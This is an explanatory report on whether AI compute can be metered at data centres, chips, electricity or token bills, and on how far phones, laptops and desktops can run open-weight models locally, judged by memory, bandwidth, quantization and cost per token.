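# Local AI inference and the future of metering AI compute

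## What would a meter for AI compute count, and where could it stand?

AI compute is the processing that computers do to build and run artificial intelligence models. Most large-scale AI work now takes place in data centres, industrial buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips, and a number of regulators, tax scholars and arms-control researchers would like to count it there. If nearly all AI computation passes through a small set of places, those places form a metering chokepoint, where nearly all of it could be counted. But a count taken there would miss any model that runs on somebody's own laptop.

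### Training, inference and their units

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer's computers process an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights until the model predicts that text well. Models read and write text in units called tokens, which are often pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). Inference means running the trained model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer or a few lines of code. Training mostly ends before a model is released, but inference happens every time someone uses it.

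Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, according to an estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argues for governing AI through its hardware. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of that, but the total across many answers can be large. Google estimated that inference accounted for 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used.

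Tokens and operations measure different things. A larger model generally performs more operations per token, and engineers keep finding ways to reduce that number. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper that calls for research on taxing tokens, gives the example of a provider whose model writes a website's code in 1,000 tokens. The provider then improves its software so that the same 1,000 tokens require half the operations. A meter that counts operations would now show half as much AI use, while one that counts tokens would show no change.

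Suppose someone in Lisbon asks a chatbot to shorten a two-page letter. Her phone sends the letter to a data centre, perhaps in Ireland, where software splits it into about 1,000 tokens. Chips that hold the model's weights process these tokens, and the model writes its reply one token at a time. The provider records 1,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens on her account, and the data centre's electricity meter advances very slightly. If she instead uses an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, her laptop does all the same steps on its own processor and can do them offline. The only meter outside the laptop that advances is her flat's electricity meter, which also counts the electricity used by everything else in the flat.

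The second case is local inference, in which the model runs on a personal device that the user controls. Her employer could also self-host the model by putting the same file on servers that it owns or rents and letting the whole staff use it. Self-hosting produces no token bill either, but it involves servers and possibly a cloud company that rents them out.

### Five places to take a count

A count could begin with the sale of the chip. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip register, an official record of who owns advanced AI chips and where the chips are. Makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and each chip might carry a unique identifier. The register would show the most an owner could compute but not how much they actually compute, since a chip in constant use would count the same as one still in its box.

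Electricity is a better guide to activity. Utilities already meter it, and the reading covers both training and inference, whoever owns the chips. The loads are large. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in eight-chip systems drawing 10.2 kilowatts each, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. But the reading isn't broken down by use. Most data centres also do ordinary computing, and Faivre and Cen expect tax officials to have difficulty separating the electricity used for AI from the rest.

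Cloud providers, which rent out computers in their data centres, hold more detailed records. They often bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much capacity each customer used and when. They may also be able to tell inference from training without reading the content of the work, because inference clusters have constant internet traffic while training clusters mostly read data stored on site. But these records exist only where one company rents from another. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on purchases of data-centre computing would give large firms a reason to build their own.

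The model provider's token bill comes closest to a count of use, though training produces no such bill. Per-token pricing is already the industry standard, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading AI usage as a commodity, so this meter is already in use. But Irwin and colleagues point out that the same sentence yields different numbers of tokens depending on the provider's software and the language. An outside auditor also has trouble checking the total, because only the provider can observe the whole process, including the reasoning tokens that many models generate before answering and that the provider may hide.

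The last place for a meter is the device itself. In principle, a phone's operating system or a laptop's processor could log each run of a model, and no other counter on the list would register the letter shortened offline in Lisbon. But the log would record private activity, on a machine that its owner controls and may be able to alter. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute governance should exclude consumer-scale hardware, and privacy is among their main reasons.

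### Who wants the number

Safety regulators want to meter compute because it has been a usable sign of capability. Large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that regulators can follow those resources to the few companies building frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

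*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the two rules with Britain's emerging code and shows that none of the three attaches any duty to inference. Ansari considers this a serious gap. A developer can now get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try many answers, which takes more inference but no further training. Caputo reaches a similar conclusion and wants regulators to monitor inference compute as well.

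Tax authorities have another motive, because employers pay payroll tax on staff but not on software, so a firm that replaces people with AI shrinks the tax base. Faivre and Cen add that a tax could put a price on harms such as strain on local power grids, spread AI's gains, and pay for the officials who oversee AI. Virginia's legislators have approved a tax that Faivre and Cen say appears to be the first in America tied directly to data-centre electricity. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale.

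Most of the thinking about physical counting comes from work on how governments could check one another's compliance with an agreement to limit AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips from the factory onwards and relying less on searching for secret data centres, because those may be hard to find, developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, and the chip supply chain is narrow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists other aids: inspections, cameras, satellite and infrared images, and the records of firms that supply data centres with specialised parts. It notes that a chain of custody for chips could still work even if a violator split its project over fairly small clusters.

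Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can do what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 peaks at 990 trillion operations a second and achieves 30 percent of that in practice. At this rate, a run the size of GPT-4's takes nearly 19 million chip-hours. As a rough example, a site with 25,000 such chips has 18 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm that 15 million went on serving customers, the remaining 3 million are about a sixth of what the run would need. Over six such months, the unverified hours add up to 18 million, which is nearly enough, so the accounts have to carry them over from month to month.

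The method can rule out a large training run because such a run needs a large block of hours, but inference jobs can be any size. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring all inference is difficult because inspectors must know of every running copy of a model. The approach they find promising is to keep the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre, which is no longer possible once the developer has published them.

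### Were the four properties of compute argued for inference too?

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is highly concentrated. Their summary covers both training and deployment, but the supporting argument is mostly about very large installations, and some of the four properties apply to inference less well than others.

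AI supercomputers are detectable because they are so large, with tens of thousands of chips, power demands of dozens of megawatts and buildings the size of several football fields. By one estimate cited in the paper, only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. Inference is also detectable when a provider serves millions of people from such buildings. But a single copy of a model can run on relatively little compute, which, according to the same paper, makes it extremely difficult to find the computer it is running on.

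Excludability means that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A cloud company can cut off a customer's inference as easily as their training. On a laptop, the possessor and the user are the same person, so no one else can refuse access. Developers also can't recall published weights, because copies cost almost nothing to make and share.

Quantifiability holds up better, at least for the hardware. Anyone can count the chips in a phone or a data centre and look up their operations per second, memory and memory bandwidth. But these figures measure capacity rather than use. To measure use in training, a regulator can ask the developer for one total per run. For inference, the total has to be added up across every user and machine, and it is only as complete as the reporting.

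The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on lithography machines made by a single Dutch firm, ASML. Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of data-centre graphics chips. This concentration helps a regulator equally whether the buyer trains models or serves them, as long as the buyer needs data-centre chips. Sastry and colleagues concede that the supply chain for computer chips in general is far less concentrated.

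So the four properties describe big clusters of special chips, and they cover inference only to the extent that it stays in those clusters. The authors expected a large amount of inference on smartphones and other personal devices, though they doubted that such devices would suit the most powerful models and did not expect any single actor to control the bulk of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion to Ansari's paper, surveys hardware mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement and finds that most target training. It adds that training and inference may become hard for a monitoring system to distinguish, which would make it hard to apply different rules to each.

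### Four things that could escape the count

People who say that the chokepoint will disappear may mean that most requests, most tokens, most computation or the most capable systems will go uncounted. These outcomes can differ widely. In an invented example, people in a small town make 100 requests to AI models in one morning. Phones answer 80 of them, using 200 tokens each. A data centre handles the other 20, which are programming jobs of 20,000 tokens each, on a larger model that performs 20 times as many operations per token.

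| Measure | On phones | In the data centre | Share that escapes the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Tokens | 16,000 | 400,000 | about 4% |
| Computation (one phone token = 1) | 16,000 | 8,000,000 | 0.2% |
| Use of the most capable model | none | all | none |

The chokepoint has gone by the first measure but is nearly or wholly intact by the others. The numbers are made up, but the pattern has some basis. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that heavy inference may need cloud infrastructure, where providers could check who their customers are, and that distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) moves other work onto hardware users control.

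The gap can also open in the opposite direction. Suppose an organisation obtains the weights of a frontier model, through theft or because the developer published them, and runs one copy on its own servers. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues thought a single copy of a model might need only a few dozen chips. That copy would account for a negligible share of the world's requests, tokens or computation, but one of the most capable systems would be running uncounted.

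Which loss matters depends on what the meter is for. A tax office that charges by the token could accept the 4 percent loss in the table, since it would forgo about 4 percent of the revenue. An inspector who has to confirm that nobody is running a forbidden system would fail if the meter missed a single copy, even if it recorded 99.8 percent of the computation.

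## What limits the models that a personal device can run?

A phone or laptop can do work that would otherwise go to a metered data centre only if the model fits in its memory and its processor generates answers fast enough to be usable. Anyone can estimate the fit and the speed from the device's specification sheet.

### Does the model fit?

A model's weights need a predictable amount of memory:

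memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, so 27 billion parameters take 54 GB. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same model takes 13.5 GB. Files labeled "4-bit" tend to be larger because they average more than 4 bits per parameter. *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the documentation for a compressed model from PrismML, a start-up founded by Caltech researchers, lists a "4-bit" build of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-27B that averages 5.2 bits per parameter and takes 17.6 GB.

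The conversation needs memory as well. For every token, each attention layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and needs them again for every later token. Software therefore keeps them in a key-value cache, and *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives its size:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are the parallel units inside a layer, and the head dimension is the length of the list that each one stores. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, so each token adds 327,680 bytes at 2 bytes per number. The context is the text a model takes into account at once. A context of 128,000 tokens, roughly a novel, adds 42 GB, about as much as the model's weights take at 4 bits. The cache grows in proportion to the context, so a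 million tokens would need 328 GB.

The cache grows more slowly in newer designs. According to *Minima-KV* (2026), only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6-27B keep a growing cache, and the other 48 keep a fixed-size state. Each token adds 65,536 bytes, a fifth of Llama's figure. A long context can still exceed a personal device's memory. PrismML puts the peak memory of the 17.6 GB build at 19.2 GB with a context of 4,000 tokens and 25.6 GB with 100,000, so a 24 GB graphics card could hold a short chat but not a long one. Quantizing the cache to 4 bits shrinks the growing part to about a quarter of its size.

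Other programs on the device also use its memory. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), a developer tested Google's Gemma 4 models on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory, about 30 GB of which was available for models in principle. By the end, other jobs had left 6 to 11 GB free, and loading a 10 GB model into that space killed the compilers those jobs were running. Phones have even less memory available for models. According to PrismML, as reported in The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*, an iPhone with 12 GB allows a single app about 6 GB.

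### How fast can it write?

A model writes one token at a time. For each token the processor has to read from memory all the weights that the token uses, plus the cache, and this reading usually takes longer than the calculation. That gives a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Apple says the memory in laptops with its best M4 Max chip delivers 546 gigabytes per second (GB/s). At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB, so such a laptop can generate at most about 40 tokens per second (546 / 13.5). With the more realistic 17.6 GB file, the ceiling falls to 31. A 100,000-token conversation lowers it further, to about 23, because its cache adds about 6.5 GB to the data read for each token.

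Published measurements fit the rule well. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI developers, has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 273 GB/s. LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running models, identified that bandwidth as the machine's main bottleneck. Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* (2025) reports ten runs of each of 13 model builds on the machine. The table below compares three of the 4-bit results with the ceiling, using file sizes from Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* The 70B file size is for Llama 3.3, which has as many parameters as the 3.1 version that Ollama ran.

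| Model | File size | Ceiling (tokens per second) | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 GB | 56 | 38.0 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17 GB | 16 | 10.8 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 GB | 6.3 | 4.42 | 70% |

The largest file is nearly nine times the size of the smallest, and the machine generates text nearly nine times more slowly with it. It seems fair to expect about two-thirds of the ceiling on this hardware.

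The rule fails at high speeds. PrismML ran a 7.2 GB model on an H100, a data-centre chip, and got 98 tokens per second, about a fifth of what the chip's memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s would allow. The chip reads a model this small so quickly that the delay in starting each step of the calculation takes up most of the time.

Software can also exceed the ceiling by getting more than one token from each reading of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Multi-token prediction works similarly, except that the model drafts its own next tokens. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* (November 2026) reports 204 tokens per second with multi-token prediction for a 5.9 GB model on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with about 1,008 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Dividing that bandwidth by the model's size gives a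 ceiling of 171. The gain depends on spare computing capacity, though, and in PrismML's earlier tests of speculative decoding on Apple's chips, the time saved did not yet make up for the time spent checking.

### Why long prompts are slow for a different reason

The tokens of a prompt, by contrast, are all available at the start, so the processor can read each weight once and apply it to every token in the batch.

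*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard test for whether bandwidth or arithmetic limits a task. The test compares the number of operations the task needs per byte read with the chip's peak operations per second divided by its bandwidth. If the task's figure is lower, bandwidth is the limit, and if it is higher, arithmetic is. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Writing a token takes only one operation per byte, because each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time. (Data centres use that idle time by batching many users' requests.) Processing a 2,000-token prompt takes 2,000 operations per byte, because each weight is read once for all the tokens, so arithmetic is the limit.

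Laptops trail data-center GPUs more in arithmetic speed, which limits how fast they process prompts, than in memory bandwidth, which limits how fast they generate text. On PrismML's 7.2 GB model, the H100 generates text about five times as fast as a laptop with Apple's M4 Pro chip and processes prompts 21 times as fast.

| Chip | Writing (tokens per second) | Reading a prompt (tokens per second) | Time to read 92,000 tokens |
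|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 Pro | 18 | 125 | 12 minutes |
| Apple M5 Pro | 26 | 393 | 4 minutes |
| Apple M5 Max | 44 | 830 | 2 minutes |
| Nvidia H100 | 98 | 2,596 | 35 seconds |

The last column is a rough calculation from PrismML's speeds, which come from prompts of only 512 tokens. Reading slows as the context fills, so the true times would be longer. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) gives 92,000 tokens as the median context on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software engineering tasks for agents, which are models that call tools over many steps. An average DeepSWE task takes about 150 tool calls. An agent writes fairly little compared with what it reads, since every file it opens and every test log it requests is added to the prompt as new text. The device doesn't have to reread old text while the cache stays in memory, but at this length a Qwen3.6-style cache takes 6 GB, which is all the memory an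 iPhone allows an app.

Data centres often read prompts on one group of chips and write tokens on another. A personal computer generally has to do both on the same chip (*HyPAIC*, 2026), so a long prompt, such as a log file, delays the output. Quantization hardly speeds up prompt reading, because it reduces the number of bytes but not the number of operations.

### What fewer bits cost

Quantizing a model to 4 bits usually reduces its quality only slightly. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several quantization methods on six tests of mathematics, science, coding and multi-step reasoning. Depending on the method, Qwen3-30B's average score at 4 bits fell by up to 0.7 points or rose by up to 2.5. Each test had at most 100 questions, so changes of that size are probably noise. At 3 bits the same model lost between 0.1 and 10.4 points. Small models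 lose more quality, which is a problem for phones because they can only run small models. The much smaller Qwen3-4B lost up to 11.3 points at 4 bits, with the largest loss coming from simple rounding, the crudest method, and between 5.4 and 26.8 points at 3 bits.

Lian and colleagues also found that quantized models often write longer chains of reasoning before they answer, which accuracy scores don't measure. For Qwen3-4B, the average increase was 5 to 43 percent at 4 bits and 25 to 292 percent at 3 bits. On one test, the 4-bit version took 292 seconds and the 16-bit version took 285, even though the 4-bit version wrote each token faster.

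Evidence on how well agents work at 4 bits is mixed. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that the share of tool calls naming a nonexistent tool rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent in one agent after quantization from 16 to 4 bits. The final score hardly changed, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) tested how agents cope when a tool is temporarily unavailable, and found no consistent advantage for either 8 bits or 4 bits. With one Qwen model, changing the prompt moved the result from a 50-point advantage for 4 bits to a 35-point advantage for 8 bits.

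Below 4 bits, short tests become less reliable for judging a compressed model. Kim cites a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that scores 96.9 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 97.7 for the original, yet solves only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks. Kim's method does better by calibrating on text that the full model wrote during agent sessions, whereas older methods mostly used short passages from the web. With this method, the model solved 47 of the 113 tasks at 3 bits and 46 at 2.5 bits (an 8.4 GB file), effectively tying with the original's 44. At 2 bits it solved 33. These results come from one developer testing one model, with a single attempt per task, but they suggest that 4 bits is not a fixed lower limit. The limit at 2 bits looks harder to overcome. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, also reports a sharp drop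 at 2 bits for all three models tested.

### Storing many parameters and reading few

Mixture-of-experts models raise the speed limit in another way. They divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only some of them for each token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b stores 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token. JetsonHacks' *llama.cpp Benchmarks* (2025) lists the model's file at 11.27 GiB, or 12.1 GB. If the DGX Spark had to read the whole file for every token, it could not exceed 23 tokens per second. Ollama measured 58, and LMSYS reports around 70 with its own software.

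The effect is larger for bigger models. On the same machine, gpt-oss-120b generated 41 tokens per second, more than nine times the speed of the dense Llama 70B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Similarly, on the developer's MacBook, the Gemma 4 model with the largest file was the fastest of the three. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 25 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token.

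The device has to keep all the experts in memory because the next token may need any of them. The stored parameters also seem to add less capability than one would expect from their number. With optional reasoning switched off, the 25-billion-parameter mixture and a dense 12-billion-parameter Gemma model each passed 84 of 87 checks on the MacBook, although the checks were so easy that a better model could not have scored much higher.

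A phone could in principle keep the idle experts in flash storage, which is slower than main memory. An opinion column in Hindustan Times reports that a new Qualcomm phone processor could run a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts in 3 GB of memory. That is 0.8 bits per parameter, less than a single yes-or-no value, so most of the model presumably sits outside main memory at any moment. The speed would then depend on how often the phone has to fetch a missing expert.

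### A 27B model in under 6 GB

The same column also cites a PrismML announcement from 17 September 2026 as a sign that AI will move out of data centres. *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* claims that PrismML's version of Qwen3.8-27B takes 5.9 GB and keeps 98.2 percent of the original's benchmark score. The columnist concluded that the model fits on high-end smartphones.

The method restricts every weight to −1, 0 or +1. A choice among three values carries log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58, bits of information, and a 16-bit scaling factor shared by each group of weights adds a little more. PrismML gives a total of 1.76 bits per weight, which works out to 5.9 GB for 27 billion weights. The file that people download is larger because current software uses 2 bits to store each three-way value. *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) reports an independent test on a 24 GB gaming card,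 where the file was 7.2 GB and memory use peaked at 8.5 GB with an 8,000-token context.

That is too much for a phone that gives an app 6 GB. PrismML's documentation for the previous generation says the three-value version does not fit on a phone, so the company offers a 3.9 GB version with two values per weight. The smaller version generates about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, according to PrismML's *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit*, and keeps 89.5 percent of the original model's score. PrismML's November announcement lists the iPhone as a platform for its newest three-value model, but even at the ideal 5.9 GB, the weights would leave almost none of the 6 GB for a conversation.

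Bartlett confirmed most of the speed claim. Bonsai 2 generated 77.6 tokens per second, 1.84 times as fast as a conventional 4-bit build of the same model. It was only 4 percent faster at reading prompts, as expected for a task limited by arithmetic. Bonsai 2 was less accurate, however. When Bartlett had both builds assign three labels to each of 47 requests, Bonsai 2 got all three right on 12 requests, and the 4-bit build did so on 19. Bonsai 2 matched or beat the 4-bit build on two of the labels but did much worse on the third, which depends on recognizing that a message refers back to something earlier. This small test covered one person's task with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't refute a 98 percent average over many benchmarks.

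PrismML's own later figures are more damaging to the September claim. In November the company published scores for Bonsai 2 on longer agent tasks alongside those of its successor, Bonsai 2.5, which has the same size:

| Benchmark | Full Qwen3.8-27B | Bonsai 2 (September) | Bonsai 2.5 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short coding problems) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
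| AppWorld (multi-step tasks across apps) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long engineering tasks) | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |

The model that PrismML had called nearly lossless solved none of the DeepSWE tasks. Its 98.2 percent score was an average over mostly short tests, where compressed models look best. PrismML says Bonsai 2.5 recovers most of the loss. Kim's 2-bit file makes that more believable, because it is a similar size (6.8 GB) and solved 75 percent as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. Compression does work and is improving quickly, but a buyer in September who relied on the 98.2 percent figure would have got a model that was good for chat and very poor as an agent.

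### From phones to data-centre chips

Most people read at 5 to 10 tokens per second, according to Engadget. The table below estimates the largest dense model that each device can run at 10 tokens per second. The estimates assume that 4-bit files take up 0.62 GB per billion parameters, that devices reach two-thirds of their theoretical speed, as the DGX Spark does, and that 4 GB is reserved for the cache and working space. The iPhone estimate reserves only 1.5 GB of the 6 GB available to the app, which is enough for a short conversation. Memory, bandwidth and power figures are the makers' specifications, except that a laptop's power is its charger's rating. Apple does not publish the iPhone's bandwidth, so the figure here is calculated from PrismML's 11 tokens per second with a 3.9 GB file. The iPhone estimate uses all of that bandwidth instead of two-thirds because the phone reached it in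 practice.

A mixture-of-experts model can be much larger than a dense model when speed is the limit, as gpt-oss-120b is on the DGX Spark, but not when memory is the limit. No personal device in the table can run the largest open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 1.4 TB for its weights alone. Engadget reports that they would barely fit on a server with eight data-centre chips.

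Reading speed is also a lenient standard, because a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. In Lian and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B wrote an average of about 18,600 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem. At the phone's 11 tokens per second, the user would wait about 28 minutes for the answer.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Largest dense model at 10 tokens per second | What limits it |
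|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max | 12 GB (about 6 GB per app) | at least 43 GB/s | a few watts | 7 billion parameters | both |
| Laptop, Apple M4 | 16 GB | 120 GB/s | up to 70 W | 13 billion | speed |
| Laptop, best Apple M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | up to 140 W | 60 billion | speed |
| Desktop, Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | up to 240 W | 30 billion | speed |
| Desktop graphics card, Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | 45 billion | memory |
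| Data-centre chip, Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 700 W | 120 billion | memory |
| Server with eight Nvidia B200 chips | 1,440 GB | 64,000 GB/s | about 14,300 W | 2,300 billion | memory |

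## Why is a token usually cheaper from a data centre than from one's own machine?

Running a model on a personal machine means paying for the machine and its electricity. A data centre spreads these costs over many users at once and over more hours of the day. A small open-weight model therefore usually costs less per token from a hosting company than on a machine bought to run it, which gives most users a financial reason to keep using data centres, where their use can be metered.

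### One reading of the weights, many users

A chip that writes for a single user leaves its arithmetic units almost idle, so it can compute a second user's token from the same reading of the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how much this saves. Suppose a model has N parameters of p bytes each, and a chip reads B bytes and performs C operations per second. If b users share a batch, one pass through the model gives each of them a token and takes

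time per pass = max(pN ÷ B, 2Nb ÷ C)

The first term is the time needed to read the weights, as in the speed formula for personal devices. The second is the time for the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter for each user. The two overlap, so the longer one sets the pace. Dividing by b gives the chip time that each token takes, and therefore its cost:

chip time per token = max(pN ÷ bB, 2N ÷ C)

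As the batch grows, the reading term shrinks and the arithmetic term stays the same. They are equal at

b* = pC ÷ 2B

and beyond that point more users only make everyone wait longer.

NVIDIA lists the H100 with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second and a top speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Ordinary models can use only half that speed, about 990 trillion, because the listed figure relies on skipping weights that are zero, which they don't allow. With 16-bit weights, b* is (2 × 990) ÷ (2 × 3.35), or about 295 users. With 8-bit weights and arithmetic, b* is the same, because each weight takes half as many bytes and the chip does twice as many operations per second. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, b* falls to 74.

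The table applies the formula to a 16-bit model with 8 billion parameters, running on an H100 rented at $2 per hour, the rate Erdil assumes.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 209 | $2.65 |
| 10 | 209 | 2,090 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 209 | 20,900 | $0.027 |
| 295 | 209 | 61,800 | $0.009 |
| 590 | 105 | 61,800 | $0.009 |

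Real providers don't get this close to the ideal. Chips don't sustain their rated speeds, large models need several chips that lose time exchanging data, and many customers will pay more for faster output, which favours smaller batches. In Erdil's full model, which accounts for these effects, an efficient provider runs an 8-bit Llama 3 70B on seven H100s, serves 136 users at once at 107 tokens per second each, and spends $0.27 per million tokens.

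Batching matters much less for prompts because the tokens of one long prompt already share each reading of the weights. Erdil estimates that chips use three to five times as much of their arithmetic capacity when processing prompts as when generating output. That would justify charging less for input tokens than for output tokens, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

### What a batch can't share

The chips have to read a separate key-value cache for each conversation in a batch. With Llama 3 70B, the cache for a 4,000-token chat takes up 1.3 GB, while the model's weights take up 70 GB at 8 bits. Once 53 such chats share a batch, the chips read as much cache as weights, and adding more users saves little. The caches also have to fit in memory, and 295 of them would nearly fill five H100s.

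Longer contexts further reduce the saving from batching. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2 has 244 GB of weights and a context of 100,000 tokens, so each new token also requires reading 36 GB of cache. On H100s at $2 per hour, those cache reads alone cost $6.06 per million tokens, whatever the batch size. A lone user's token requires reading 280 GB in total, so batching can cut the cost by a factor of eight at most. (DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about a sixth of Mistral's size per token, but this requires extra arithmetic.) An agent working through long files therefore gains less from a data centre's batching than someone having a short chat.

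Batching saves less memory reading per token in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If a model uses one in 32 of its experts for each token, chosen at random, then by Erdil's formula a batch of b tokens needs a share of the experts equal to 1 − (1 − 1/32)<sup>b</sup>. That is 3 percent for one user, 64 percent for 32 users and 96 percent for 100. Batching 32 users would therefore cut the reading per token to only 64 percent of what a lone user needs, compared with a thirty-second in a dense model.

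Once a batch uses all the experts, b* is 295 multiplied by the ratio of stored to active parameters. Kimi K2.5 stores a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token, according to *HyPAIC*, so it would need about 9,200 simultaneous users to reach b*. The maximum saving on weights is still about 295-fold, as with a dense model, but only a service with thousands of simultaneous users can come near it. A company that hosts such a model just for its own staff would probably have too few.

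### Paying for idle hours

The calculation so far assumes there are always enough requests to fill a batch. But a chip costs nearly as much when idle, so the cost per token also depends on utilisation, the share of the hardware's time or capacity spent on useful work. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured this effect by sending between 1 and 200 requests per second to three open-weight models on rented H100s. Mixtral 8x7B, running on two of these chips, cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second.

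The high figure is roughly the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens generated per hour. The two chips cost $13.96 per hour and, at one request per second with 256 tokens in each answer, generate only about 920,000 tokens. For another model, Qwen3-30B in 8-bit form, the cost per token at one request per second was 36 times the cost at full load.

One request per second is 86,400 a day, which is probably more than most offices send and far more than one person does. A hosting company can pool customers whose busy hours differ, while a laptop usually sits idle when its one user is asleep.

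### A $4,699 machine against a hosted 8B model

The DGX Spark, the desktop machine from the previous section, now costs $4,699, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia says 'local AI is here'*. If its owner writes it off over four years and runs Llama 3.1 8B on it without pause, at the 38 tokens per second that Ollama measured for one request at a time, it generates 4.8 billion tokens at $0.98 per million before electricity. If the owner uses it only 5 percent of the time, or 72 minutes a day, it generates 240 million tokens at about $20 per million.

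Electricity adds $0.33 per million tokens if the machine draws its full rated 240 watts while working and the owner pays $0.188 per kilowatt-hour, the American household average that *HyPAIC* uses. The true figure is probably lower, since machines rarely draw their full rated power.

Hosting companies charge much less for tokens from the same model. On 21 February 2026, LLM Stats' *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* listed prices of $0.10 per million tokens from Cerebras and Hyperbolic, $0.20 from Together and Fireworks, and $0.22 from Amazon's Bedrock. These companies charge the same rate for input tokens, whereas a prompt costs the Spark's owner almost nothing because the machine reads prompts for this model at 7,614 tokens per second. The right-hand column below therefore adds four prompt tokens for every token written.

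| | 1 million tokens written | The same, plus 4 million tokens of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Spark, constant use, with electricity | $1.31 | $1.34 |
| Spark, 5% use, with electricity | $19.90 | $20.30 |
| Spark, electricity only | $0.33 | $0.34 |
| Hosted | $0.10–0.22 | $0.50–1.10 |

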